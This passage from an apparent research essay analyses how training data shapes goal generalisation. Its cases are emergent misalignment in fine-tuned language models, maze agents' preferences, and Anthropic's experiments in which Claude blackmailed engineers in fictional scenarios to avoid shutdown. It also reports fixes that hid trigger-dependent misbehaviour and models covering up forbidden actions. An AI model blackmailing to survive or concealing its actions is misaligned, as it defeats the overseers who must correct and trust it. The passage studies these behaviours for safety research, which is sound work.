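Li and colleagues changed the format of the training data but kept its content the same, rewriting advice as computer code and code as advice. For example, a question about taste in music became a request for a function that returns the model's favorite style. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

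They also extracted a "misalignment direction" from the activations of each fine-tuned model. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical), while those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing a medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised its misalignment to 15.3%. So a model's own direction can control its misalignment, as the persona experiment found, but that direction can differ between datasets.

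These results suggest that the models learned something between "harmful about medicine" and "harmful about everything", which weakens with distance from the training data. A description length based on English sentences wouldn't predict this or the effect of format. A length that took the model's own representations into account might predict both, but someone would have to measure it.

The timing of emergent misalignment also fits poorly with the simplest version of the efficiency argument. If the general policy lowers the loss most for a given change in the weights, it should appear early, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the training task before they become broadly misaligned. Stopping training early prevented broad misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Only 2 of the 12 open models tested became misaligned consistently, and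 both had more than 200 billion weights. Li and colleagues found emergent misalignment in models with 14 to 32 billion weights, so the size threshold probably depends on the training data and the criterion for misalignment.

Some of the effect may not come from learning to be harmful. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange. The highest-rated answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the lowest-rated ones. Fine-tuning on any new data can weaken earlier safety training, and an explanation based on pointing to a harmful concept doesn't account for that.

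*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of emergent misalignment as contested and cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. It also cites work in which attempted remedies produced models that passed standard tests but misbehaved when the context contained certain triggers. Description length can account for this result. If the remedy adds examples of good behavior in other contexts, limiting the bad behavior with a condition such as "only in contexts like the original training data" then shortens the total description.

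### Which objects do maze agents prefer?

Goals are easier to vary systematically in simple agents. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to find objects, such as a red cross or a black ring, in mazes. Some agents had one goal object throughout, and others trained on a second goal object after the first. In 190 cases, training also included distractor objects that gave no reward.

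They then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. The 24 objects, which included colors and shapes that had never been goals, made 276 pairs, and each agent had 100 attempts at each pair. Training had not taught the agents how to choose between most of these objects.

For the 108 agents trained without distractors, Brown and Young tested whether the choices were consistent. They gave each object a score for each agent and modeled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

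σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Scores based on three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted its more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about half for guessing. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences, but this doesn't show that those preferences can be predicted from training, because the scores came from the agents' own choices.

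Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than color. An agent trained to find a red cross would tend to prefer a blue cross to a red ring. Crosses had the strongest effect of any feature and black had the weakest. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even when the second goal didn't share the feature. When the two goals did share a feature, that feature became more valuable, and the new feature gained less value than it would have alone.

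### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of goals alone. It describes the agent by ten numbers, as many as there are colors and shapes in the experiment (four colors and six shapes), compared with the 4.8 million weights in the actual network. If φ lists an object's features and w contains the ten numbers, the object's value is

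v = φ · Sw.

The matrix S determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. If the maze contains only one object, the agent reaches it with probability σ(v).

The method simulates training by adjusting w to increase this probability for the goal. A term that rewards some randomness, with strength τ, stops the increase when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. If training continues to that point, the new numbers are

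w + (1/τ − v) Sᵀφ / ‖Sᵀφ‖²,

where v is the goal's value before training. Only the shortfall in value drives learning, and more salient features get more of the credit.

The table applies this formula to an invented example in which 1/τ is 5, all values start at zero, and S doubles the effect of shape relative to color. An object's value is the sum of its color and shape values.

| Training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross |
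|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Black cross | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.2 | 1 | 4.8 |

After training on a red cross, the agent values a blue cross at 4 and a red ring at 1, so it chooses the blue cross about 95% of the time. It also values a black cross at 4, so a second stage of training on a black cross only has to add 1. Most of that increase goes to the cross shape and only 0.2 goes to black, while red keeps its value of 1, so the agent prefers red to black. Training on the black cross first reverses this preference.

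The full model uses the same 57 adjustable constants for all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured its error by the KL divergence between the predicted and observed choices. The model had a lower error than every alternative they tried, including a version that ignored everything except the last goal. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two stages well.

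A version that treated both stages as simultaneous did nearly as well. The order of training therefore matters in some cases but explains little of the overall variation. All the agents used the same kind of network, with one random seed per training sequence.

Brown and Young didn't measure the complexity of any goal, but their KL divergence and the 57 constants could together give a two-part code for the behavior of all the agents. The KL divergence is the average extra code length for the agents' choices when the code uses the model's predictions. The total length of the two-part code would measure how simple the pattern across agents is, rather than how simple each goal is.

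A simple guess based on description length wrongly predicts that Brown and Young's agents would favor color over shape. Pixels show color more directly than shape, so the goal "red" should have a shorter description than "cross". The guess does fit the earlier agents, which chose a yellow gem over a red line. Image networks like Brown and Young's often rely on shape, and a useful complexity measure would have to account for that. The matrix S does, but only because Brown and Young estimated it from the agents' behavior.

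Conditional complexity better explains why early goals persist. A code for the second stage of training alone doesn't need to mention red. But if the code describes how to change the network after the first stage, removing the network's preference for red takes extra bits and keeping it takes none. The starting weights W in K(goal | W) therefore have to include the effects of earlier training.

### Making rare mazes common

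Training history also includes the designers' choice of mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied what happens when few training mazes distinguish the intended goal from its substitute.

Suppose a mouse is trained to reach cheese in mazes, with rewards between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most α in average reward. If α is at most ε, training that accepts any policy within ε of the best average reward may accept this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy can fail badly when the cheese is usually away from the corner.

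Their alternative is to minimize the worst-case expected regret. Regret is the difference between the most reward a policy could have gotten in a maze and the reward it got. The corner-seeking mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner but a lot when it isn't, so an adversary that looks for mazes with high regret will show it more and more mazes with the cheese elsewhere. If the mouse can see the whole maze, some policy has zero regret in every maze, so any policy whose worst-case expected regret is within ε of the minimum has an expected regret of at most ε for every distribution of mazes.

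Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on mazes that mostly had cheese in the corner. With ordinary training, about 10% of the mazes had to have the cheese elsewhere for agents to learn to pursue the cheese rather than the corner. All the regret-based methods taught agents to pursue the cheese with only 1% of such mazes. The most advanced adversary worked at every share above zero that the researchers tried, down to one maze in 100,000, but it needed to know the highest possible reward in each maze.

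Adversaries could fail when they had to estimate the best reward possible in a maze. In another game, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that had learned to value keys themselves would collect more than it could use in the test mazes. The advanced adversary estimated the best reward from the best result so far. This estimate was often too low because the mouse rarely did well by chance when chests were scarce. Mice trained with this adversary did worse than those with ordinary training.

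The theorems cover what training could produce without modeling which goals it favors. The two-part code from the CoinRun example makes more specific predictions. With N training mazes, e bits per exception and a difference of d bits between the goals, the longer goal gives the shorter total once

αNe > d.

With the same invented values as before (1,000 bits for d and 5 bits for e), this happens at a share of 0.2% for 100,000 mazes and 0.02% for a million.

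One comparison fits this account. When the cheese was usually on a dish, ordinary training needed only about 1% of mazes to have the cheese away from the dish. When it was usually in the same corner, 10% of mazes had to have it elsewhere. Recognizing a dish is presumably about as hard as recognizing cheese, so d should be small, while always going to the same corner doesn't require recognizing any object. But the formula also implies that ten times as much training would cut the required share to a tenth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training for substantially longer made only a slight difference in the dish mazes, so the agents weren't simply minimizing code length.

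Regret-based training also requires the right reward in every maze the adversary finds. Language model designers usually can't list every situation that matters or score every response correctly, so they need training that generalizes beyond its examples.

### Cases and reasons

Anthropic tested several kinds of training after finding that its Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the extra training, it misbehaved 22% of the time.

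They first trained Claude on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which it had resisted the temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. Next, they generated responses with instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, then removed those instructions before training. Claude made the right choice in every example in both sets, but in the new set it often explained its values too. The best version of this training reduced the rate to about 3%, and expanding the data to about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

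A different dataset gave the same improvement with only 3 million tokens. In these conversations, a user, rather than Claude, faces an ethical dilemma, and Claude gives advice. The resulting model also did better than the others on a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the test-like scenarios, almost never committed blackmail, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from that training.

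The misalignment rate was about 1% when Claude had rewritten each piece of advice in the conversations to agree better with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%, so the subject of the conversations wasn't enough by itself. It isn't clear whether the rewritten advice worked because it gave better reasons or because it was better in other ways, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

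They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the improvements from the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues didn't measure how many bits the model learned from each dataset, but we can estimate this for the first one. Suppose the model itself wrote the responses and also gave in to temptation in 22% of the training scenarios. Keeping only the other 78% gives the model log₂(1/0.78), or about 0.36 bits, to learn per example. This is the KL divergence, which is the number of bits requential coding would use, so the total for 10,000 examples is at most about 3,600 bits. The responses with ethical reasoning differ from the model's usual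 ones throughout, so they should contain many more bits for it to learn. The estimate correctly predicts which of the two datasets had the larger effect.

A two-part code also suggests why reasons might carry over further. A rule like "never take the bait in a story about a rival AI" is enough to predict the choices in the test-like scenarios, but not the explanations. If stating an ethical principle takes 5,000 bits and knowing it saves 2 bits on each of 8,000 explanations, the best model includes the principle.

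But a measure of total structure would probably have ranked the advice dataset too low. Epiplexity usually grows with the amount of data, and the advice dataset was 28 times smaller than the largest set of test-like scenarios. To have the same epiplexity, it would have needed about 28 times as much learnable structure per token. It more likely contained less structure in total but more structure relevant to the tests.

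Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This agrees with the weak results from test-like scenarios, but makes the other datasets' success look less general. However, those experiments used older models and a limited set of tests. Lindsey was also writing about newer models, and mentioned attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

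Kutasov and colleagues had already found one sign of this narrowness when Claude misbehaved more in scenarios where the AI had a different name. Almost all of Claude's safety training concerns an assistant called Claude, so "behave well" and "behave well as Claude" fit that training about equally. As with bad medical advice, the data don't determine whether the policy includes the condition, but here the model partly learned the narrower policy. Counting the bits needed to state the condition would have predicted the broader policy in both cases.
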